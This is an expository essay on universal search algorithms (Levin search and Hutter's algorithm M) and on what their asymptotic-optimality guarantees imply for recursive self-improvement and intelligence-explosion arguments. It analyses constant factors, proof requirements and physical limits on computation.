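# What asymptotically optimal problem solvers imply about recursive self-improvement

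## What universal search guarantees and what self-improvement means

A universal search algorithm is a single program that solves every problem in a broad class almost as fast as the best program for that problem, even if nobody knows what the best program is. The slowdown can be enormous, but it does not grow with the size of the problem. The mathematician Leonid Levin announced the first such algorithm in 1973. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, published another in 2002 that handles some problems Levin's cannot. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the system that makes the next improvement. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think such a process could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level.

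If universal search, a single short program, comes within a constant of every rival, an AI that rewrites itself seems to have only that constant to gain. Some people have gone further and argued that self-improvement is unnecessary, or that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The usual reply is that the important gains come from better constants, prior knowledge and learned ways of searching. Whether any of this follows depends on exactly what the theorems prove and which kind of improvement people mean.

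### Levin search

Levin was interested in problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, where the task is to assign true or false to each of the n variables in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Trying every assignment can take 2^n trials, but each trial is quick. Soviet researchers called this exhaustive search *perebor*. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) describes two claimed proofs, from 1959 and 1969, that no method can avoid it. Both relied on formulations of the problem that researchers later abandoned. The modern formulation is whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

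Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, defined a general type of search problem. Given a string x, the task is to find a string y of comparable length such that a property A(x, y) holds, where some algorithm can test the property in time comparable to the length of x. ("Comparable" means that neither quantity outgrows a fixed power of the other.) Most of the two-page paper concerns six problems, now called NP-complete, to which every problem of this type reduces. Universal search comes from the paper's second theorem, which Levin stated without proof. For any problem of this type, there is an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of x.

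The algorithm itself is simple. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it, it works like this:

1. Take all the programs that one can write in some fixed programming language. Each program p is a string of bits, and l(p) is its length.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give program p the fraction 2^-l(p) of the total computing time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share.
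3. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, run a verifier on it, a fast procedure that tells whether the solution is correct.
4. Stop at the first candidate that passes.

The programs' shares of the machine's time, 2^-l(p) for each program p, must not add up to more than 1. The Kraft inequality from coding theory guarantees this if no program in the language is the beginning of another.

Suppose that program p solves instance x, and write time⁺_p(x) for the steps p needs on x plus the steps needed to check its answer. The total time of Levin search is then at most

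2^l(p) · time⁺_p(x).

Levin search gives program p one step in every 2^l(p), so by the time the search has run for 2^l(p) · time⁺_p(x) steps, p has finished and its answer has passed the check. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, including checking, gets 1/1,024 of the total, so the search has a correct answer within 1,024,000 steps. If the same program needs a million steps on a harder instance, the limit rises to 1,024 million, which is still 1,024 times the program's own running time. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the limit would be about 1.05 billion. The search stops earlier if another program finds a correct answer first.

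The bound holds even if nobody has identified p. If any program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time (in a number of steps below some fixed power of the length of the formula), Levin search also finds them in polynomial time, with a larger constant.

A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs side by side. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with a timing proof due to Ray Solomonoff. In a round with a budget of t steps, the computer runs each program of up to log₂ t bits for t · 2^-l(p) steps. If no answer passes the check, it doubles t and starts again. All the rounds up to a budget of T add up to less than 2T steps, so Chedid puts the bound at 2^(l(p)+1) times the program's own time, twice the parallel figure. This assumes the last round gives the program exactly the time it needs. Otherwise,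 because t doubles each round, the search can take nearly twice that long. The 10-bit program above first gets its 1,000 steps in the round with a budget of 1,048,576, and by the end of that round the total can have reached 2,097,150 steps.

Hutter also discusses a cruder scheme from Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. It gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on, so the k-th program is slowed by a factor of about 2^k. Levin search is itself a program on that list, so the cruder scheme is at most a constant factor slower than Levin search, and the two are equal by the asymptotic standard. Hutter still recommends Levin search in practice because that constant is rather large.

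### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search can distinguish good programs from bad ones only by checking their outputs, and many problems have no quick check available. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. As far as he knew in 2002, checking a product took at least as long as computing one with the best method he compared, so Levin search offers no advantage. His own algorithm, M, uses proofs about programs instead of checking their answers.

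M starts from a program or formal specification q that fixes which function it is to compute. Three processes then run in parallel on the instance x:

- **Process A, with 10 per cent of the time**, writes out the proofs of a formal logical system in order of length. Some of these proofs end in the statement that a program p computes the same function as q on every input, and that a second program, t_p, gives an upper limit on p's running time. A adds each such pair to a list.
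- **Process B, with 10 per cent**, takes the pairs on the list and computes the time limits for the actual instance x. Each pair gets the fraction 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) of B's time. When a limit comes out lower than the lowest so far, its program becomes the current favourite.
- **Process C, with 80 per cent**, runs the current favourite for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the favourite afresh before each round. When the program halts within its round, C prints the result and shuts everything down.

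No verifier is needed, since a proof already vouches for every program that C runs. And because C runs one program at a time, the running time of a good program no longer has to be multiplied by 2^l(p). Hutter proved that for every program p with the required proofs, and every instance x,

time_M(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p.

Here t_p(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and time_tp(x) is the number of steps it takes to compute that limit. The two constants are

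d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof(p))+1) · O(l(proof(p))²),

where O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". So d_p depends on the length of the rival program and of its time-limit program. The additive constant c_p depends on the length of the proof that links p to q, and through the proof on q and on the choice of logical system. Neither constant depends on x.

The numbers come from how machine time is divided among processes A, B and C. Fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs have l bits or less, and checking one takes on the order of l² steps, so A reaches the right proof after at most 2^(l+1) · O(l²) steps of its own, or ten times that in total machine time. B needs 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x) steps to compute the limit, again times ten. While C waits for both, it can run worse programs for up to four times the sum of these two times, which gives the factor of 40. The 5 comes from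 C alone, because its doubling rounds can take four times t_p(x) and it has only 80 per cent of the machine. Giving C a larger share would bring the 5 down towards 4, but d_p and c_p would grow in proportion.

For a 10-bit program with a 10-bit time-limit program, d_p is about 42 million. For a 100-bit proof, roughly a dozen characters of text, c_p is about 10^32 even before the squared term. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous". He points out that process A does not depend on x, so a version of M that keeps its list from one instance to the next incurs c_p only once.

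Suppose q is the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices, which needs about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method that needs c·n^2.81 steps for some constant c, and computing that number takes time that grows only as the square of log n. M therefore multiplies matrices in at most 5c·n^2.81 steps plus terms that become negligible as n grows, so it is faster than q on large enough matrices. If a provably correct method with a proven limit of d·n² log n steps exists, M already runs within about 5 times that limit on large matrices, even though nobody has found the method.

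The factor of 5 applies only when the time limit is quick to compute. If the only known limit on a program is its actual running time, the bound becomes (5 + d_p)·time_p(x) + c_p, which again has a large multiplicative constant. Chedid proposed a variation that would replace Hutter's terms with a single factor proportional to the square of the proof length. His derivation assumes that the search ends with a budget no larger than t_p(x). This assumption fails when p solves an instance in fewer steps than the search needs to reach the proof, so the bound for those instances must still include the time spent finding the proof.

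### What "asymptotically optimal" means

The phrase has an exact meaning, and the order of its parts matters. An algorithm S is asymptotically optimal for a class of problems if

for every problem in the class and every program p that solves it, there are constants a_p and b_p such that, for every instance x, time_S(x) ≤ a_p·time_p(x) + b_p.

The constants a_p and b_p can depend on the rival p, but the same pair must hold for every instance x, however large. For Levin search, a_p is 2^l(p) and b_p is zero, provided that time_p(x) includes the time spent checking. (Levin's 1973 statement has an added term that may grow with the length of x.) Hutter's algorithm has the same multiplicative constant, 5, against every rival with quickly computable time limits, and only the constants d_p and c_p depend on the rival. Its bound uses the rival's proven time limit, which may be well above the rival's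 actual running time.

In a 2010 abstract on ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, a page of an online archive for computational complexity research, Luca Trevisan describes Levin's algorithm as at most a constant factor slower than "any other fixed algorithm". The word "fixed" is essential because the constants depend on the rival algorithm. For any instance x, someone could write a program with the answer built in, which would only need to print and check it. If the same constants covered every rival, Levin's algorithm would have to solve every instance in little more than checking time, and P would equal NP, which most complexity theorists do not believe. So the constants have to grow as rivals contain more knowledge. In Levin search they double with every bit of the rival program, and Trevisan studied whether this exponential growth could be made polynomial.

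A hypothetical example shows when the constants matter. Suppose a 10-bit program solves instances of size n in 2^n steps and a 40-bit program solves them in n² steps, including checking. The longer program is faster from n = 5 onwards. Levin search satisfies both bounds, 2^10 · 2^n and 2^40 · n², but the longer program's bound only becomes the lower one at n = 41, where it is about 1.8 × 10^15 steps. For smaller instances, the lower bound comes from the shorter program, even though the asymptotic guarantee holds throughout.

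Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, also distinguishes asymptotic results from what he calls "true" time-optimality. A theorem with unspecified constants does not determine how best to divide a limited amount of computing time among candidate solutions to a single problem.

Both theorems also have conditions. Levin search needs a fast verifier, and Hutter's algorithm needs a formal specification of the problem. The speed of Hutter's algorithm is also compared only with that of programs for which there are proofs of correctness and of a time limit. Hutter thinks these requirements are often mild for well-specified problems, since people who invent algorithms usually prove that they work, but his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. He could not simply have dropped the proof requirement, because Manuel Blum had shown in the 1960s that some functions have no fastest program,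 only an endless sequence of ever faster ones. M avoids this difficulty by excluding programs without proofs. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that M itself does not meet the proof requirement. A proof inside the logical system that M computes the same function as q would also show that the system is free of contradictions, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Recursive self-improvement

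"Improvement" is a less precise word than "optimal", and writers on self-improving AI use it in several senses. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy starts with efficiency, so a program improves if it solves the same problems faster or with less memory. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's.) He then calls an improvement "trivial" if the old and new algorithms belong to the same complexity class, and "fundamental" if they belong to different ones, such as NP and P. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A longer version of the same work, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), uses "linear" instead of "trivial".

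P and NP are classes of problems, so they describe algorithms only loosely, through their running time. If a programmer replaces a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes n², the gain counts as trivial in Yampolskiy's scheme because both are polynomial, even though the speedup exceeds any constant factor for large n. The universal search theorems instead separate gains that stay below some constant factor from gains that outgrow every constant. A trillionfold speedup on all instances is trivial by either standard. Yampolskiy warns that the notation of complexity theory can hide constants so large that the asymptotically slower algorithm is faster in practice. He adds that the scheme suits programs with one task better than general intelligence, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

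Self-improvement becomes recursive when the thing that improves is also the thing that does the improving. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels:

- Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better. Virus writers use it to escape detection.
- Self-improvement tunes a program to its task, as a genetic algorithm does when it adjusts parameters, and usually runs into diminishing returns.
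- Recursive self-improvement can replace the original algorithm with a different one, and do so repeatedly, with each version better than the last at producing the next.

He imagines applying an optimising compiler to its own source code. The compiler might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more passes. In his view, buying more memory is not recursive improvement either, because it does not make the system better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory would qualify.

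Yampolskiy also writes that a true recursive self-improver would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make ever larger gains. The definition is better without this claim, because whether the gains shrink, hold steady or grow is the question in dispute. The compiler that improves itself twice and then stalls has also gone through the same loop as a system that never stalls.

### Explosions and singularities

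The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the mid-1960s. He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly describes an upgraded system as better able to find further upgrades, and says that if the pace of this increases, an explosion may follow once the system passes some critical level of ability. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says Good's idea had more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far or how fast it goes afterward.

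Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, supplies the definitions that this vagueness calls for:

- A singularity is an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time.
- A speed explosion is a rapid increase of computational resources, and a speed singularity an infinite one.
- An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase of intelligence to far beyond the human level.
- An intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time.

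Hutter quotes a simple argument for a speed singularity by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI. It begins with computers doubling in speed every two years. If AI systems running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within that time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in this strict sense.

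More speed is also not the same as more intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, their interaction does not change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much thinking can extract from a given amount of information. Hutter argues that when two programs behave identically except that one is faster, it is unclear whether the faster one is more intelligent. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. He does not claim a sharp boundary between speed and intelligence, since many algorithms give better answers when they have more time.

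The optimality theorems compare only running times. Levin search and the program it is compared with both end with an answer that passes the verifier, and Hutter's M computes the same function as the program it is compared with. Anyone who argues from these theorems to a conclusion about intelligence therefore needs a further premise connecting running time to intelligence. They also need to specify whether they mean a singularity or an explosion, because a limit on growth rules out a singularity but may leave ample room for an explosion. Hutter considers turning the whole planet into the best computer that physics allows. Growth would stop at a finite level, but he thinks the outcome would be so different from the present that people could reasonably treat it as an approximation to a true singularity.

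## The argument that only a constant factor remains to be gained

Levin search is already within a constant factor of every rival, and nobody has to improve it for that to be true. Someone who takes this as a reason to doubt self-improvement can put the case as follows:

1. A solver S is slower than any program for a class of problems by at most a constant.
2. Any improved version of S is itself a program for that class.
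3. So no improved version of S beats S by more than a constant.
4. A gain of a constant factor is unimportant.

If all of this is true, an AI that already has such a solver gains nothing important by rewriting itself. The theorems support the first three statements where they apply. The dispute is over the fourth statement and the word "constant" in the third, which readers can easily mistake for a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

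### Why the first three statements hold

When S is Levin search and a fast verifier exists, premise 1 is Levin's theorem. The bound holds separately for each instance that a program solves, so it also applies to programs that solve only part of the class.

An ordinary AI system can also easily satisfy premise 1. If it spends half its time on Levin search and the other half on whatever methods its designers prefer, it is at most 2 · 2^l(p) times slower than any program p. This is true even if the designers' methods are useless, so we can infer very little from premise 1 about how good a system is on problems of ordinary size.

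*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that premise 2 holds even though a recursive self-improver is a long series of programs and nobody knows in advance where the series ends. One fixed machine can run the starting system, simulate each revision in turn, and then run the final solver. The number of revisions needs no limit, as long as the rules for making and choosing them are computable. The final solver is also itself a program with a definite length. For Hutter's algorithm M, the premise is narrower, because M's guarantee covers only successors with proofs of correctness and of a time limit.

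The conclusion in 3 then follows, but only for software. Hutter uses the same machine model for every program, including M. One reason is that a designer can speed up a Turing machine by any chosen factor by giving it a larger alphabet (the linear speed-up theorem). A successor that moves to faster chips gains speed, but S would gain about as much from the same chips.

### A different ceiling for every successor

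The theorem establishes that each improved version's advantage over S has some limit. It does not establish that one limit holds for all versions, because the constant depends on the version. There may be no largest constant, just as there is no largest whole number. "No improved version beats S by more than a constant" can mean either claim, but "only a constant factor remains" suggests that one limit holds for all versions.

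Levin's bound shows how the limit grows. Suppose that on some instance x, Levin search takes G times as long as a successor p, including the time to check p's answer. Levin search never takes more than 2^l(p) times as long, so

G · time⁺_p(x) ≤ 2^l(p) · time⁺_p(x), which gives G ≤ 2^l(p), or l(p) ≥ log₂ G.

A program that beats universal search by a factor G must therefore be at least log₂ G bits long. A thousandfold advantage needs at least 10 bits, and a trillionfold advantage needs at least 40, or five characters of text. These minimum lengths drop by up to two bits if Levin search runs in rounds on an ordinary computer. A 100-bit successor may be up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times faster. For a 1,000-bit successor, the limit is about 10^301. *Goedel Machines*, the paper that proposes a program able to rewrite itself after proving that the rewrite is useful, puts the typical slowdown of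 Levin search far above 10^1000. An advantage of 10^1000 needs a program of at least 3,322 bits, or about 415 characters, which is still short.

These figures are upper limits on the gain. Most 1,000-bit programs solve nothing, and a good one may beat Levin search by a factor much smaller than 2^1000, because Levin search stops as soon as any program finds a correct answer. Levin's theorem does not establish whether successors close to the limit exist, which depends on the problem.

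The factor 2^l(p) is the slowdown from not knowing which program to run. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a small example. The designer of a planning program often has to choose between depth-first and breadth-first search, and the wrong choice can slow the program by a factor of 10,000 or more if it forces the computer to move data from fast memory to disk. Running both in parallel takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone, so the one bit of information that identifies the better method saves about a factor of two. With 1,024 equally plausible methods, identifying the right one would take 10 bits and save a factor of 1,024.

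Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, works out a similar case in which a program searches for a hidden string of n bits by testing candidates in order. In the worst case it needs 2^n tests, and each bit revealed in advance halves that number. For a 40-bit string, revealing 30 bits reduces the worst case from about 1.1 trillion tests to 1,024. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) states that if a new encoding makes a solution Δ bits shorter, universal search finds it 2^Δ times faster. A better prior over programs can therefore reduce the constant factor.

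Levin search also matches part of the speedup from some improvements without being changed. *The program is still there* (2026) restates Levin's bound with a measure called Kt, the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p) among the programs that produce a given answer, where l(p) is a program's length in bits and t(p) is its running time. Levin search needs about 2^Kt steps, so adding one bit to the program raises the bound as much as doubling its running time. Suppose an improvement makes the best known program 1,024 times faster. If it adds only 4 bits to the program, the bound for Levin search falls by a factor of 64, and the program's lead over that bound grows only 16-fold. If the improvement adds 30 bits, the bound does not fall, and the lead grows 1,024-fold.

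A successor's length can also overstate its lasting advantage. Sunehag uses the example of a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with only a few pieces is won, drawn or lost. The table is large, but a short program can generate it from the rules of chess, given a great deal of computing time. More generally, suppose a starting program of l bits spends T steps building a successor p without any outside information. Levin search also runs the short program that builds p and then runs it, so apart from a few extra bits of instructions, its time is at most

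2^l · (T + time⁺_p(x)).

On instances so large that T hardly matters, the limit on the gain depends on the length of the starting program, however long the successor is. On smaller instances the successor has a further advantage, because it did the T steps of work once, while Levin search has to repeat them for every instance. Chess endgames never become large instances, so the program with the stored table keeps this advantage. If the successor contains outside information that no short program can generate, that information adds to the length of every program that builds it, and the limit rises.

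### What remains to be gained over Hutter's algorithm

A successor can be faster than Levin search by a large factor on instances of every size. How much faster it can be than Hutter's M depends much more on the instance. M's bound has the same factor of 5 for every rival algorithm whose time limit can be computed quickly, and Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later told him the factor could be reduced to any number above 1. The other terms in the bound are of lower order but enormous.

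Take the 10-bit program from the previous section, with its 10-bit time-limit program and its 100-bit proof. Suppose it needs n³ steps on an instance of size n, including checking, and that computing its time limit takes (log₂ n)² steps. The formula for c_p leaves one multiplier unspecified. If that multiplier is 1, the step counts are roughly these:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | 10^9 | 10^45 |
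| Bound for Levin search | 10^12 | 10^48 |
| M: 5 times the program's time limit | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^45 |
| M: computing the time limit | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 |
| M: finding the proof | 10^36 | 10^36 |
| Bound for M, total | 10^36 | 5 × 10^45 |

On the small instance, the proof search accounts for nearly all of M's bound. The program itself runs 10^27 times faster than that bound, and Levin search's bound is far lower than M's. On the very large instance, the proof search is negligible, and only the factor of 5 is left to gain. M's bound drops below Levin's at about n = 10^11. At that size, the program itself needs about 10^33 steps, which would take about 30 million years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

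A longer proof moves the crossover to much larger instances. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10^309, and the factor of 5 becomes the largest part of the bound only when n is above 10^102. So M has a common ceiling for all provable successors, but no common instance size from which the ceiling applies, because the additive constant still depends on the successor.

Hutter comes close to the constant-factor argument in a second theorem. He applies M to the shortest program that provably computes a function. The resulting program is both among the shortest provable programs for the function and asymptotically the fastest, apart from the usual constants. He concludes that searching for longer programs cannot improve the growth rate and saves "at most a finite number of computation steps", which in the example above is about 10^36.

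All of this depends on M's restriction to provable programs, as Blum's speed-up theorem shows. Blum constructed a function that has no fastest program. He went through a list of all programs and made the function's values differ from the output of any program that answers too quickly. A program that computes the function has to work out which entries on the list this rule has eliminated. A longer program can store the results for the first hundred entries, or the first thousand, in a table and skip the slowest part of the work, so for every program that computes the function there is a faster one with a longer table.

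M is also a program for such a function, so some other program is faster than M by more than any constant factor. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because M's logical system contains no proof that the faster program is correct. Premise 1 is therefore true of M only if "any program" means any program with the required proofs.

### Whether a constant factor is unimportant

It is hard to find anyone who asserts premise 4 outright as a claim about AI. Writers on the subject answer the argument more often than they defend it. Two of the clearest answers come from Hutter, who proved one of the theorems, and Schmidhuber, whose group Hutter worked in at the time.

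Complexity theorists have good reasons to leave constants out of a general theory. A constant changes with the computer and the programming language, while the growth rate of an algorithm's running time usually carries over from one reasonable machine to another. An algorithm with a better growth rate is also faster on large enough inputs, whatever the constants are. But constants still matter to someone who has to solve a particular problem on a particular computer by a deadline, because they affect how long the answer takes.

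In *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, the first version of his paper, Hutter (2000) warned that O() notation can be "severely misleading". O(1) stands for any quantity that stays below some fixed number, so 10^42 = O(1) is correct. In the 2002 version he added that readers could take the whole paper as another warning about O(), since it shows the importance of constant factors and even of the lower-order terms that the notation drops. He also pointed out that programmers did not use the n^2.81 method for multiplying matrices, because its constant is so large that the ordinary n³ method is faster at every size that occurs in practice.

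Hutter also suggests ways to reduce his own constants. Better theorem provers could replace the brute-force listing of proofs. More speculatively, he mentions proof formats that in some circumstances let a computer check proofs exponentially faster. He thinks these could reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of 10^36 is about 120, so if this worked, it would turn a hopeless algorithm into a usable one without changing its growth rate. Hutter ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes. He writes that the known examples suggest slow ones, though this may only reflect "our inability to do better".

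Schmidhuber answers that constant factors matter, as they do in an Olympic 100-metre race, where the last runner's time is only a constant multiple of the winner's but he still loses. The comparison is a good one because the race has a fixed length. Asymptotic theory describes what happens as the size of a problem grows without limit, while most people need to solve an instance of a given size.

Levin search and M (if M does not keep its list of proofs) ignore everything they found on earlier problems when they start a new one. A solver that learned from earlier problems could reduce its constants, but Schmidhuber notes that asymptotically such learning "does not buy anything". Anyone who dismisses self-improvement because it changes only the constants would have to dismiss this kind of learning for the same reason, which makes premise 4 hard to accept.

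Premise 4 also fits poorly with what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. Sunehag's criterion is that each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger one with the same resources. This criterion does not depend on the growth rate of running time. A successor that needs half as much work for the next comparable improvement meets it for that step, even though a factor of two is a small constant that theorists would ignore.

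The strongest support for premise 4 comes from problems for which every known method takes exponential time. A computer that can run 2^40 trials can test every assignment of true and false to a formula with 40 variables. A program that does the same search a thousand times faster can handle about 50 variables, and one that is 2^100 times faster can handle 140. A speed-up of G adds log₂ G variables, so even a very large constant speed-up allows only a modest increase in size. By contrast, for a method that takes n³ steps, a thousandfold speed-up allows instances ten times as large, and a speed-up of 2^100 allows instances about ten billion times as large.

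*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, examines a related argument that relies on this effect. One step in that argument is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can. The essay replies that careful programming and specialised hardware can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. If this lets an agent solve problems two or ten times as large, the difference is hard to call slight. This reply is fair for methods whose running time grows moderately with problem size, but weaker for exhaustive search, where going from 40 variables to 80 takes a speed-up of 2^40, or about a trillion.

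The essay's better answer for the exponential case is that an agent rarely has to solve a problem exactly and in its worst form. It cites a travelling-salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities, for which researchers found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. No constant-factor speed-up of exhaustive search that fits in a short program would be nearly enough to solve an instance of that size. The gain came from accepting a slightly worse answer and using methods suited to the instance. An exact solver's asymptotic guarantee does not cover this gain, because an approximate solver performs a different task.

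## The argument that an optimal solver makes self-improvement unnecessary

A self-improving AI starts out as a program. Levin search runs all programs, so it also runs this one, through every rewrite. This suggests a bolder argument than the one about constant factors. Below, the seed is the self-improver's starting code, and l(seed) is its length in bits.

1. The seed is a program.
2. Levin search runs every program, and it gives the seed the fraction 2^-l(seed) of its time.
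3. Running the seed includes running everything the seed turns itself into.
4. So Levin search solves every problem that the self-improver solves, at most 2^l(seed) times more slowly.
5. So nobody needs to build a self-improver.

Statements 1 to 4 are true if a fast verifier exists and the seed works without outside information. They are also true however many times the seed improves itself. If it makes k improvements, which take T₁, T₂, …, T_k steps, before the final version solves instance x, the earlier limit for a program that builds its own successor becomes

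2^l(seed) · (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k + time⁺_final(x)).

The sum in brackets is the time the self-improver would take by itself. More improvements can change this sum, but not the factor in front of it. If a 1,000-bit seed grows into a million-bit program after 50 rewrites, the factor is still 2^1,000, and another 50 rewrites would not change it. Levin search also does not have to test whether a rewrite was an improvement, because it checks only the final answer.

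*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the idea behind Levin search from single problems with checkable answers to whole agents. It is mainly about AIXI, Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A computable relative, AIXItl, is based on the assumption that some program of at most l bits behaves reasonably intelligently while using at most t steps per action. Before each action, AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for t steps and follows the one with the best output, which takes about 2^l · t steps in total. The paper compares this method to typing monkeys, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. The same comparison appears in Hutter's first version of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which describes the constant factor as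 "very large".

The programs inside AIXItl keep their working memory from one action to the next, so they can include a program that improves itself over the agent's lifetime. Roughly, the theorem is that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXItl is one. But the theorem covers only programs that estimate their own future reward and come with a proof that they never overestimate it. Each program must also be able to carry on from actions that other programs chose, which is a serious obstacle for a self-improver that learns from its own experiments, because most of the time it would see only the results of actions that other programs chose.

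### A search that contains a better search

Hutter's 2002 paper contains a small case with the same structure as the inclusion argument. It concerns SIMPLE, the cruder scheme from Li and Vitányi's textbook, and SEARCH, their version of Levin search in rounds.

SIMPLE slows the k-th program on its list by a factor of about 2^k. That program is at most about 2 log₂ k bits long, so SEARCH slows it by a factor of at most about k², apart from a constant. For the hundredth program, k² is 10,000, while SIMPLE's factor is about 10^30.

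Hutter pointed out that SEARCH is itself on SIMPLE's list. If SEARCH is at position s, SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a factor of about 2^s, which is the same for every k and every instance. SIMPLE therefore does not scale worse as k grows, contrary to what Li and Vitányi suggested.

By the reasoning of step 5, nobody needed to invent SEARCH, since SIMPLE was already running it. Hutter still recommends SEARCH because 2^s is so large. A program of l bits cannot come much before position 2^(l/2), so even if SEARCH fitted into 20 bits, it would be at about position 1,024 or later. SIMPLE would then not execute the first step of SEARCH until about step 10^308, which no real computer could reach.

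### How long a seed could be

The constant in the inclusion argument is 2^l(seed), and Levin search must actually perform that many steps for each step of the seed. It may stop sooner because another program finds an answer, but then the self-improver played no part in finding it.

A 1,000-bit seed is only 125 characters long, but its factor is about 10^301. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^25, or 2^85, in a year, which is enough to give an 85-bit program a single step. Doubling the machine's speed adds one bit to this length, and a thousandfold speed-up adds ten.

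Physics sets an upper limit on the number of operations. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the big bang, on about 10^90 bits. He starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits the operations that a physical system can perform in a second according to its energy E. The limit is 2E/πħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The matter within the observable universe has an energy of roughly ρc² · c³t³, where ρ is its density, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe. Multiplying the rate by the age, and ignoring small numerical factors, gives

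number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

With Lloyd's values of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and 10^10 years, this comes to about 2 × 10^119. He also derives a second form, (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which gives about 3 × 10^121 for the same age. Lloyd's 10^120 lies between the two, and he claims only a rough order of magnitude. The Kurzweil Library's *The Computational Universe* (2006), a notice of a later book by Lloyd, gives 10^122. More recently, ZME Science still gave 10^120 in an article on Kurian, a researcher who puts the total for all complex life on Earth at about 10^60. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because a hundredfold increase in operations adds fewer than 7 bits to the longest seed that Levin search can reach.

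Schmidhuber imagined a computer with the mass of the sun, assuming a physical limit of about 10^51 operations a second per kilogram. Within a minute, it might find a new 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run. He expected the search for such a program of 300 bits to fail for centuries to come, because the speed of light limits how fast the machine could acquire more mass. At 2 × 10^81 operations a second, finding one would take about 3 × 10^21 years.

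The table shows roughly how long a program Levin search could run to completion with each of these budgets.

| Budget | Operations | Program that needs 1 step | Program that needs 10^20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 operations a second for a year | 3 × 10^25 | 85 bits | 18 bits |
| All complex life on Earth, by Kurian's estimate | 10^60 | 199 bits | 133 bits |
| Sun-sized computer for a minute | 10^83 | 276 bits | 210 bits |
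| The universe so far, by Lloyd's estimate | 10^120 | 399 bits | 332 bits |

The last row assumes that the search runs programs one at a time, in rounds. A fully parallel search would also have to store the state of every program it had started, and 10^90 bits of memory would run out when programs reached a length of about 299 bits.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) made the same calculation with the extra factor of two for working in rounds and got 397.6 bits. He concludes that a search without prior information is not guaranteed to have found a program longer than about 400 bits. He takes this as evidence that incremental learning is important, since two separate 200-bit discoveries take far less work than one 400-bit discovery. Schmidhuber writes that constants beyond 2^500 "do not even make sense within this universe", and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds"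 would consider 2^500 finite. By Lloyd's figure, 2^500 is about 10^30 times the number of operations available so far. A search would need 10^181 times the number available to execute one step of a 1,000-bit seed.

Waiting for more total computation does not help indefinitely. The physicists Krauss and Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the total information any civilisation can process in the future.

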